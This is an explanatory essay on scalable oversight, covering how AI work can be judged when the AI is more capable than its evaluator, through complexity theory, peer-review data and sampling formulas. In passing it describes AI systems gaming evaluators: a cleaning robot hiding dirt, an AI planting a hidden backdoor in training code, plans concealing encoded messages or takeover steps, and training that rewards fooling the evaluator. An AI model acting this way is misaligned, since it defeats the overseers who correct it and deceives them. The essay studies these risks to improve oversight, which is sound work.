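# Evaluating the reasoning of AI systems more capable than their evaluators

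## What evaluation is, and what it means for it to be the bottleneck

Evaluating an AI system means judging what it produces, such as whether an answer is right, a proof holds, or a program works. If only twenty of a system's hundred answers are right, the system is of little use to someone who cannot tell which twenty, and a company training it to do better has to know which answers to reward. When AI systems did worse than people at most tasks, a competent person could usually spot their mistakes. That becomes less certain as systems match or outdo the people who check them, and a number of researchers now argue that checking AI output, more than producing it, will limit the pace of progress.

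This difficulty predates computers. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that a heart valve needs replacing. The cardiologist is the generator, the person or AI system that produces an answer, argument, proof or program. The patient is the evaluator, who judges what the generator produced, though an AI system or a fixed procedure can also fill this role. The ground truth is the correct verdict on the advice, in this case whether surgery is the better course, whether or not the patient can reach that verdict. Often the patient never does, because when the operation goes well, nobody learns what would have happened had the patient waited.

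The capability gap is how far the generator's ability on a task exceeds the evaluator's. It varies by task, even between the same two people. A cardiologist is far better than a patient at reading an ultrasound of the heart, but the patient knows better how hard a long recovery would be for them.

Verification is a narrower thing than evaluation: a procedure that settles whether something meets a stated condition. The patient can verify that a prescribed dose lies below the maximum printed on the leaflet, and needs no medical skill to do it. The check is conclusive about the dose and says nothing about whether this is the right drug. (Many authors use "verification" more loosely, for checking of any kind, expert review included.)

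Patients who cannot verify medical advice judge it by what they can see, such as how clear and complete it sounds. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) had participants rate the trustworthiness of medical answers from doctors and from an AI system, whose answers the researchers had sorted by accuracy. The low-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.06 and the doctors' answers averaged 3.85, which the study treats as similar. The participants were giving their honest opinions and had no reason to be careless.

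### What an evaluator judges, and what for

The patient could judge three things: the answer, the argument for it, and the process that led to it. The answer is "have the operation". The argument is that the valve has narrowed by a certain amount and that patients in that state do better with surgery. The process includes details such as whether the cardiologist looked at this year's scans or last year's. The three can easily differ in quality. A careless process sometimes yields the right answer, and a generator can give a persuasive argument for a wrong one.

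An evaluator who cannot work out the answer to a yes-or-no question alone has no way to check a bare "yes" or "no", but asking for the argument can make evaluation possible. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and they listed yes-or-no questions as an exception. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also wanted an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. An explanation helps only if it bears on whether the answer is right. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which describes using AI agents to design algorithms, reports that when a language model's proof-like argument contains an error, the researchers often cannot tell whether it is an honest mistake, a shallow imitation of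 reasoning, or text that training has optimised to look correct. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to know something about how the argument was produced.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes judging the research process by how well the staff in charge understand the work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the staff responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If the staff could not explain what they had built, development of that piece would stop until they could. A team could therefore fail even if its code worked.

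People also evaluate for different purposes, and which errors matter depends on the purpose. The simplest purpose is choosing among outputs. If a system writes fifty versions of a program and an evaluator picks one, only the order matters, so an evaluator who scores everything too generously picks just as well as a strict one. Deciding whether to rely on a single output, as the patient with one recommendation must, is harder because the evaluator has to judge whether it is good enough, not just better than the rest.

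Evaluation is also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs are scored, and the system shifts towards whatever scored well. People cannot score millions of outputs, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model's scores then train the main system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same division of labour after release, when a cheap AI monitor watches the system because closer oversight of every action would be too expensive. It acknowledges that such monitors will be less accurate than the closer oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. A capability gap is therefore part of the ordinary design, even where human experts could still do the judging themselves. Training also carries a risk that the other uses do not, because an evaluator who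 rewards the wrong kind of program not only makes one bad choice but also teaches the next model to write more programs like it.

### Two senses of "bottleneck"

The claim that evaluation is the bottleneck can mean that review is too slow or that it is inaccurate. These problems have different remedies, so we should consider them separately.

Take slowness first. A laboratory's AI system proposes 1,000 candidate results a day, of which 20% are correct. The laboratory's experts can review 10 a day, and they never make a mistake. On average 2 of the 10 turn out to be correct, so the laboratory gains 2 good results a day while some 198 others lie unread in the pile. If the system now proposes 10,000 candidates a day, the laboratory still gains 2. If it doubles its reviewing to 20 a day, it gains 4. It also gains 4 if the system improves so that 40% of its candidates are correct. As long as there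 are more candidates than reviews,

good results per day = reviews per day × share of candidates that are correct.

Because the formula depends on the quality of the candidates and not their number, a laboratory that is short of reviewers still benefits from generating better candidates, but not from generating more of the same quality.

A cheap filter in front of the experts changes the sum. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work out how many candidates an expert must read for each correct one that the filter lets through:

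1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)),

where *p* is the share of candidates that are correct, *r* the share of wrong candidates that the filter rejects and *f* the share of correct ones that it rejects by mistake. With no filter and *p* at 20%, the answer is 5, which agrees with the laboratory's 2 good results from 10 reviews. A filter that throws out half of the wrong candidates and none of the correct ones brings it down to 3, and the laboratory's yield rises to about 3.3 a day. If the filter can also rank what it passes, a larger pile becomes worth having again, since the laboratory can raise the bar and still fill its experts' day. Nie and colleagues built a filter of this kind out of language models and tested it on mathematics problems with known solutions. Compared with letting the same models vote, it cut the wrong solutions that reached human reviewers by 46% on average, while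 both methods operated under the same low limit on false rejections.

Software companies already face this shortage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a "2x" mandate. AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to approve. The number of requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. They were accepted as often as other requests, though acceptance rates don't measure the quality of the code.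 This is only one company, but it shows that when reviewers are short, a company can keep up its output by having people check less of it.

There are reasons to expect the shortage to grow. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that better generation lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, while even with better checking, someone must still check each paper in turn. Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same asymmetry. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power, but the cost of verifying the result runs into the limits of human time, so "human verification bandwidth" comes to constrain growth. This conclusion is theoretical and rests heavily on the assumption that verification stays tied to human time. Anthropic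 has made a similar prediction about its own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote its *When AI builds itself* as saying that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if staff cannot review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, writes it.

Now suppose that the laboratory's experts do make mistakes, and that some wrong candidates contain a flaw too subtle for any of them to see. Hiring more experts with the same training lets the laboratory read more of the pile, but it will accept more good results and more subtly flawed ones in the same proportion, so the results it accepts will be no more trustworthy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes mistakes that people make for lack of time, attention or care as tractable, and poor judgements that they make on hard tasks even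 with perfect information and extended time as fundamental. A second careful reader can catch a slip, but rereading doesn't help when none of the readers has the expertise to see the flaw.

Mathematics has both problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), checking "has become the expensive step", because AI systems can write papers much faster than anyone can referee them. The same notes describe automated provers that store each intermediate result and build on it. If a weak evaluator decides what gets stored, false lemmas accumulate and ruin the whole run, however much computing power the prover has.

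Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output goes beyond what experts can understand. They may well be right about the order, but the first problem also tends to lead to the second. An organisation that is short of human reviewers will hand the reviewing to AI, as the company with the "2x" mandate did, and it then depends on how accurate the AI reviewer is. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence where the AI reviewer shares blind spots with the system it reviews. More money and staff could in principle fix slow evaluation, but not the inaccurate evaluation that can result from it.

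### Where the idea comes from

Research on this problem is called "scalable oversight". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name, although its abstract uses "scalable supervision". Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The true test of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on visible dirt may learn to hide it. Because the user can judge the work but lacks the time, Amodei and colleagues looked for ways to get more out of a small number of thorough evaluations, for example by having the robot learn which quick signs predict their results.

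Six years later, the emphasis had moved to evaluators who lack the ability to judge a system's work, however much time they have. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". In its example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might accept only what the model says consistently and backs with reasonable-sounding evidence, but nothing guarantees that this works. At the end, experts assess how well the non-experts did. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the problem arises both because frequent human evaluation is expensive and because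 complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all.

Also in 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation". He called this a very general principle and supported it with examples from computer science to consumer products. It was one of his main reasons for optimism about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He hoped to have AI systems do most of the alignment research while humans concentrated on judging the results. If judging is easier, people can supervise work that they could not have done themselves, or not nearly as fast. He allowed for exceptions, and he expected deliberately deceptive outputs to be much harder to judge. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the more cautious claim that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve.

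Leike's principle is compatible with the claim that evaluation is the bottleneck, if that means evaluation is too slow. The principle compares the effort of judging one piece of work with the effort of producing it, while a bottleneck depends on how much work arrives and who is available to judge it. A mathematician may be able to review a proof in a hundredth of the time needed to write it, but mathematicians will still fall behind if a machine writes ten thousand proofs a day. The principle does conflict with the claim in its other sense, that evaluators cannot judge the work accurately however long they take.

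Those who reject the principle that evaluation is easier than generation argue that it describes a selected set of cases. People buy, delegate and hold contests over things they can check, so everyday life offers many examples of easy checking and few of hard checking. An evaluator certifying that a program is secure has to consider every place where a flaw could be, while a generator trying to hide one needs only a single place, and the wider the capability gap, the better it can choose that place. On this view, evaluation could be harder than generation for the very work people would most like to hand over to AI. Past experience would give little warning of this, because evaluators can't distinguish work with a flaw nobody can find from work with no flaw.

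## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

The principle that evaluation is easier than generation gets much of its appeal from theoretical computer science, which has a precise version of it. That version covers fewer tasks than people often assume, and much of the dispute about AI concerns tasks it does not cover.

### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows as the input gets longer. In the question "Is this number the product of two primes?", for example, the input can be any whole number. A question belongs to the class P if some program always answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. Roughly speaking, computers can answer these questions efficiently. A question belongs to the class NP if every true "yes"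 has a certificate, which is extra information that lets a program check the answer within the same kind of limit. No certificate may pass the check when the right answer is "no".

The pair 13 and 17 is a certificate that 221 is the product of two primes. An evaluator who is given the pair can check it by multiplying the two numbers and confirming that both are prime. Without the pair, the evaluator has to factor 221, which takes six divisions if they try each prime from 2 to 13. The work grows enormously as the number gets longer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses two primes of 1,000 digits each. Checking the pair takes a split second, but recovering it from the product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference. Trying one prime after another would take more than 10⁹⁹⁵ divisions, and although much better methods are known,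 they are also far too slow at this size. Whoever built the number, however, only had to pick two primes and multiply them.

A program that can answer a question efficiently can also check an answer efficiently, by ignoring the certificate and working out the answer itself. Every question in P is therefore also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, meaning that for some questions a program can check a certificate efficiently but no program can find the answer efficiently. Nobody has proved this. The conjecture concerns only questions whose "yes" answers have easily checked certificates, and it can't be used to estimate how many of the tasks people want done are of this kind.

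### What the generator hands over

The 221 example can support opposite conclusions, depending on which tasks one compares. Producing a number that is the product of two primes is easy. Checking that a number is such a product is also easy if its factors are given, but hard if the number is large and its factors are not given.

The P versus NP conjecture compares checking unaided whether a number has a given property with checking it using a certificate. People who argue that evaluation is harder than generation tend to compare producing a number with checking it without a certificate, and they are right about that comparison. A generator can multiply two huge primes in a moment, but an evaluator given only the result could not confirm in a lifetime that it is the product of two primes. If the generator also supplies the primes, the evaluator can confirm this easily. The difficulty of evaluating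 an AI system's work therefore depends a good deal on whether the work has a certificate and whether the system can be made to supply it.

Some claims may have no short certificate. Suppose that a program takes a single 64-bit number as its input and must never crash. Any input that crashes it is a certificate of the flaw, since anyone can run the program on that input to check. If the program never crashes, there may be no comparable certificate of that fact. Testing all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible inputs at a billion a second would take about 585 years. *Testing v. informal reasoning*, while defending the value of tests, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's general point that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent.

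Questions of this kind, where a "no" has an easily checked certificate, make up the class co-NP. "Does this plan have no hidden flaw?" follows the same pattern. One flaw refutes the claim, but establishing it requires ruling out every possible flaw. Sometimes a single proof can do this. If the program only prints its input and stops, one argument covers all 18 billion billion cases. But nothing guarantees that every safe program, let alone every safe plan, has a short proof of its safety. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of a plan that might contain a secretly encoded message. Seeing the whole plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that there is no message.

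Judging the opening of a long strategy can be harder still. Whether a move in a game is good depends on whether the player has a strong answer to every reply, then to every reply after that, and so on to the end. Questions about games with a limited number of moves belong to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory if it may take as long as it likes. One lost game does not settle whether the opening was bad, since the player may have blundered later. A complete strategy would settle that it was good, but if the opponent has ten possible replies on each of twenty turns, the strategy must cover 10²⁰ sequences. The same commenter suggests that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world may be more like this. (Debate between AI systems attracts interest partly because, in theory, it lets a limited judge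 settle questions in PSPACE.)

The theory explains why an evaluator may find it easy to confirm a reported flaw and very hard to confirm that no flaw remains. It doesn't prove that evaluating an AI system's plan is infeasible, because these classes describe how the work needed for the hardest cases of exactly defined questions grows with the size of the input. Many individual cases are easy, and "is this plan safe?" has no exact definition.

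### Leike's cases and his exceptions

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike supports the principle that checking is easier than producing with examples from formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. The formal problems include searching for a proof and finding values that make a logical formula true. The principle is well supported for these problems because a proof or set of values can be checked directly, without repeating the search.

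Leike argues that spectators who could never play a sport at a high level can still see who won, and usually who is ahead. He explains that a competition wouldn't be worth watching if the audience couldn't follow it, or if anybody could play it well. This explanation is convincing, but it also supports the complaint that such examples are selected for being easy to check. How easy checking is also depends on what one is judging. In chess, the rules settle who won, and counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but whether a sacrifice was sound depends on all the replies that might follow. Leike grants that evaluating a position well can be difficult.

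Leike points out that comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. Food supplements are his counterexample, because buyers can't measure the active ingredient without laboratory equipment, and poor products are often widespread. For jobs, he argues that it would be uneconomical for an employer to spend as long judging an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If quicker judgement didn't work, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that put no effort into performance reviews should outperform the rest. This gives some reason to think that employers judge better than chance, but it doesn't show how much better, and Leike does not claim that they get a perfect signal.

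He also names tasks for which the principle fails. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but judging whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. The same is true of hashing the picture, which means turning the file into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. As with the product of two large primes, the hashed picture becomes easy to check if the generator also provides the original, because the evaluator can hash it again and compare.

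An AI system may also construct its output to mislead the evaluator. Leike's example is training code written by a malicious AI system. Someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, and an evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will pass the code. Leike thinks such outputs might still be easier to evaluate than to generate.

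The other caveat is that code is harder to evaluate when the evaluator cannot safely run it. People usually find out what a program does by running it, but if it might attack the computer it runs on, someone has to review it first. He writes that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

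### What the NeurIPS experiment measured

Leike gives numbers for only one case, academic review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. He reports that review committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated for a talk or "spotlight".

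Both figures match an experiment that the conference's organisers ran in 2021, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They gave a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 203 of the 882 papers analysed, or 23%, which gives Leike's 77%. But each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so two committees deciding at random would have agreed on about 65%, mostly by rejecting the same papers. The 77% also includes 118 papers that were counted as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those, agreement falls to 73%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

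The 94% agreement rate is much weaker evidence than it looks. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights, the other chose 25, and only 3 papers appeared on both lists. The rate is high because both sets passed over the great majority of papers, and choosing at random at the same rate would also have produced about 94%. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that disagreement over the papers chosen for talks and spotlights was only 8% below the random level, compared with 35% for acceptance overall. Their analysis suggests that decisions would be more arbitrary at a more selective conference.

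Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong, as two committees would if both accepted papers by counting references. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give this example in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, which revisits the original version of the experiment. They had run it at the 2014 conference, where committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Since they had no ground truth, they compared reviewers' scores with how often each paper had been cited seven years later. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but they did correlate among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are a rough measure of merit, as they acknowledge, but if the pattern carries over to AI-written research, human reviewers would be better at rejecting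 weak results than at choosing among strong ones.

Leike's basic observation holds up under this check, since 12 hours of reviewing does provide some information about 1,000 hours of work. He limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is sensible because the committees decide on acceptance. The experiment did not measure whether an accepted paper's claims are true.

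### Wentworth's halting programs

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that people think verification is easier than generation because they have problems in NP in mind. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the intuition amounts to saying that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

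This argument compares writing a program that halts with checking an arbitrary program that comes without a proof, and several commenters objected to the comparison. One noted that the generator gave no evidence that its program halts. An evaluator could require a proof with every program and return any proof that is too hard to follow. Another commenter pointed out that trivial programs are also trivial to check, because a program with no loops or recursion obviously halts. The impossibility result rules out a single method that works for all programs, so an evaluator may still be able to check the one program it has to judge.

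The longest exchange began with a critic who offered a simpler example, a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A generator can be sure of succeeding by building a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking for a taller pile. Another commenter observed that websites follow a similar policy. Harmless HTML, the code behind web pages, is easy to write but hard to recognise as harmless, so many sites let users write only in a simpler format. Such rules make the evaluator's task easier, but they also require the evaluator to reject correct work that nobody can make clear enough to check, and a system much more capable than its evaluator might produce a lot of such work.

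Sending work back helps only when the evaluator notices that something is unclear. A defender of Wentworth's argument replied that an adversary would look for outputs that only seem clear. The critic accepted that the evaluator has to search everywhere for one hidden flaw, but argued that the evaluator could get help. Showing that software is secure is extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of a security hole is usually quite easy. If a second AI system finds the hole, a person may only have to check the report. The critic said that a counterexample would have to be a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

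The defender answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. A hole that nobody can confirm is real also can't be confirmed as an example of the problem, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence. The critic reasonably replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so if unconfirmable flaws were common just beyond human ability, we should also find flaws that take people 10 or 100 hours to confirm, or that only specialists can confirm. Some fields also have an external test, since someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. The critic had looked at entries to a contest for harmless-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and had found the tricks relatively easy for laypeople to recognise once someone pointed them out.

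This informal look at one contest with human entrants supports the claim that people can confirm reported flaws in code. It gives less reason to expect that they could confirm flaws devised by a much more capable system. Another commenter raised a problem that remains even if every report is easy to confirm. An AI system could keep reporting flaws, and people could keep fixing them, without ever showing that none were left. At some point, people have to trust the system when it reports nothing. Wentworth's halting example refutes the principle as a universal law, but it doesn't establish how much of the work people want from AI is like the halting problem.

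### Easier is not the same as easy

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this issue. He guessed that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify and therefore expects people to be able to delegate alignment work to AI. Wentworth expects such delegation usually to fail, for the same reason that he thinks most of the goods in his house are flawed. He believes that if he researched one of them in depth, such as his refrigerator or keyboard, he would usually discover defects that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them.

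Commenters disputed this account of Christiano's view. One said that he thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Another objected that Wentworth had replaced the claim that verification is "easier than generation" with the claim that it is "easy". On this objection, a refrigerator with hidden defects counts against the principle only if building a better one would take less effort than noticing the defects.

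Suppose that designing a refrigerator takes 10,000 hours and assessing one thoroughly takes 200. Evaluation is then fifty times easier than generation, but a buyer who spends two hours on it will still miss a lot. The relative ease explains why people buy refrigerators instead of building them, though it doesn't ensure that they buy good ones. This may not matter much for ordinary goods, because a refrigerator with a few unnoticed defects still keeps food cold. Wentworth replied that for AI a single property can be decisive. If people's survival depends on a system not deceiving its overseers, and nobody can verify that it doesn't, verifying its other properties is not enough. He added that people can generally outsource whatever is easy to verify, so achieving the hard-to-verify property becomes the main bottleneck. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than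 you think* that alignment research may contain many tasks whose results are hard to verify.

The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* also covered difficulties that have little to do with computing power. Someone choosing the best refrigerator by their own long-term values cannot write those values down as a condition for a program to test. A customer who commissions software could in principle demand a formal proof that it does what they want, but stating exactly what they want may take as much work as writing the software. In other cases, the criterion is clear but the information needed to apply it is missing. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and the product fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part was at fault. One commenter concluded that arguments from complexity theory were irrelevant because the refrigerator question isn't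 a formal problem. A certificate can only show that a condition holds, so someone must first specify the condition.

### Wei's conditions for easy verification

According to Wei, some tasks are easier to verify than others, and people can make a task easier to verify. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose but years to test. Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train an AI system on a task. His example of a problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by sophisticated guessing and checking, has tackled problems of this type. Conference papers meet the five conditions much less well.

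| Condition | Packing 11 hexagons | Judging a conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes: a smaller outer hexagon is better | Only in part: committees disagreed on 23% of papers |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No: about 12 hours by Leike's estimate |
| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Only as far as there are reviewers |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes | Doubtful: scores of accepted papers did not predict citations |
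| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by size | Reviewers give scores, but the scores are noisy |

People can make verification easier by doing some of the work in advance. Checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer doesn't have to read every submitted solution line by line. This preparation is worthwhile when there are many solutions to check, as in training. An answer key requires someone to have already solved the problem, so it can't help with an open research question. Tests don't require a prior solution, but they cover only the cases their author thought to include. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, though it took engineers years to build. This is true of the features users can see, but a layperson won't learn from an afternoon on the site whether it leaks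 their messages.

Wei derives what he calls "verifier's law" from these conditions: the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify, and will be much better at verifiable tasks than at others. The mechanism is plausible, since a system trained on quick and accurate scores can learn from many attempts. The word "proportional" is imprecise, because he offers no scale for either quantity. His main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. As he notes, though, a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore measure progress best on the tasks that are easiest to evaluate, and those measurements are a poor guide to how well AI systems do work that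 is hard to check.

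## How an imperfect evaluator lets wrong answers through

When work comes without a certificate, evaluators will sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. How much these mistakes matter depends partly on how often the generator is right. If the generator is rarely right, an evaluator that correctly judges nine answers in ten can still accept more wrong answers than correct ones.

### The share of accepted answers that are correct

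Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are correct. The evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 90 correct answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

To put this generally, let *p* be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all the answers, a share *ps* is correct and accepted, while a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. So

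share of accepted answers that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is 1 divided by the number of candidates an expert must read for each correct one in Nie and colleagues' formula, where *f* has a different meaning.

In the example, *p* is 0.10, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.10. If the evaluator improves so that *f* falls to 0.01, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50% to 91%. If instead the evaluator stays the same but the problems get harder, so that *p* falls to 0.01 while *f* stays at 0.10, the share drops to 8%, and eleven of every twelve answers the evaluator accepts are wrong.

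The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before evaluation, the odds that an answer is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*, and acceptance multiplies them by *s*/*f*. An evaluator with *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.10 multiplies the odds by 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Raising *s* to its maximum of 1 would increase the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 50% to 53%, so most of the possible improvement comes from lowering *f*. To get back to 91% on the harder problems, the evaluator could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,100.

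### Why sampling more does not raise the share

A developer with spare computing power can have the generator keep trying until the evaluator accepts an answer. This makes the developer more likely to get an answer, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more trustworthy. Attempts at a problem are independent, so earlier rejections give no information about the next attempt. The first accepted answer is a random pick from the answers the evaluator would accept, and in the first example half of those are wrong.

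Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact version of this limit. If the generator produces *N* answers and the developer submits a random one of those accepted, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

share × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*),

where *A* is the chance that the evaluator accepts any one answer, *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The part in brackets approaches 1 as *N* grows, and the share doesn't change. In the first example, *A* is 18%, which gives these results:

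| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The developer gains a lot from the first ten samples and almost nothing after twenty. Real systems show the same gap between the two columns. Iyengar cites tests in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was given thousands of attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems. It produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that a figure like the first is useful in practice only with a verifier that can certify the correct answer, which most fields don't have.

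The limit applies to an evaluator that only accepts or rejects. If the evaluator gives scores and the developer submits the top-scoring answer, more samples can improve the result, but only if the answers with the highest scores are more likely to be right. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak evaluators. On one set of mathematics problems, picking the top-scoring answer succeeded 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection based on accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it succeeded only about 43% of the time, worse than asking a single judge once.

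An evaluator's false rejections matter most when the system has few attempts at each problem. Iyengar studied an AI system that repairs software, using a language model to judge its patches. When the system had one attempt at each problem, submitting only the patches that passed the judge lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the system had no others to submit. With four or more attempts, a strict judge helped.

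### Resampling in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing new programs until one passed a set of tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks that each have an ordinary set of tests and a much more thorough one. The ordinary tests served as the evaluator and the thorough tests as the ground truth. On HumanEval, each model wrote at least 200 programs per task.

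Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the share of tasks GPT-4o solved on its first try, so those models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried.

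Stroebl and colleagues then counted the harm done by wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8, and finding no passing program earned nothing. With a 4-point penalty, accepted programs earn points on average only if more than 80% of them are correct. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though making attempts lost no points. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

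This decline is consistent with the formula, which gives a fixed share for any number of attempts at a single problem. Across a collection of problems, the model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later come mostly from hard problems, where *p* is low and more of the accepted programs are wrong. For some models the decline was much more gradual, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. They also studied only human-written tests and short programs.

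In their finding about weak models, what they call the false positive rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted, using HumanEval, and found the opposite trend. The ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true. Suppose that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests pass every correct program. Then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes fewer mistakes even though a larger share of them pass. On problems where the strong model was right only 10% of the time, if *f* stayed at 31%, only 26% of its passing programs would be correct.

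### Training on the evaluator's verdicts

Unlike sampling, training changes the generator. If the evaluator's verdicts supply the reward, the generator can get more reward either by making wrong answers right or by making them acceptable to the evaluator. The evaluator can't tell these apart, so training discourages only the mistakes that the evaluator catches, and the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones it accepts.

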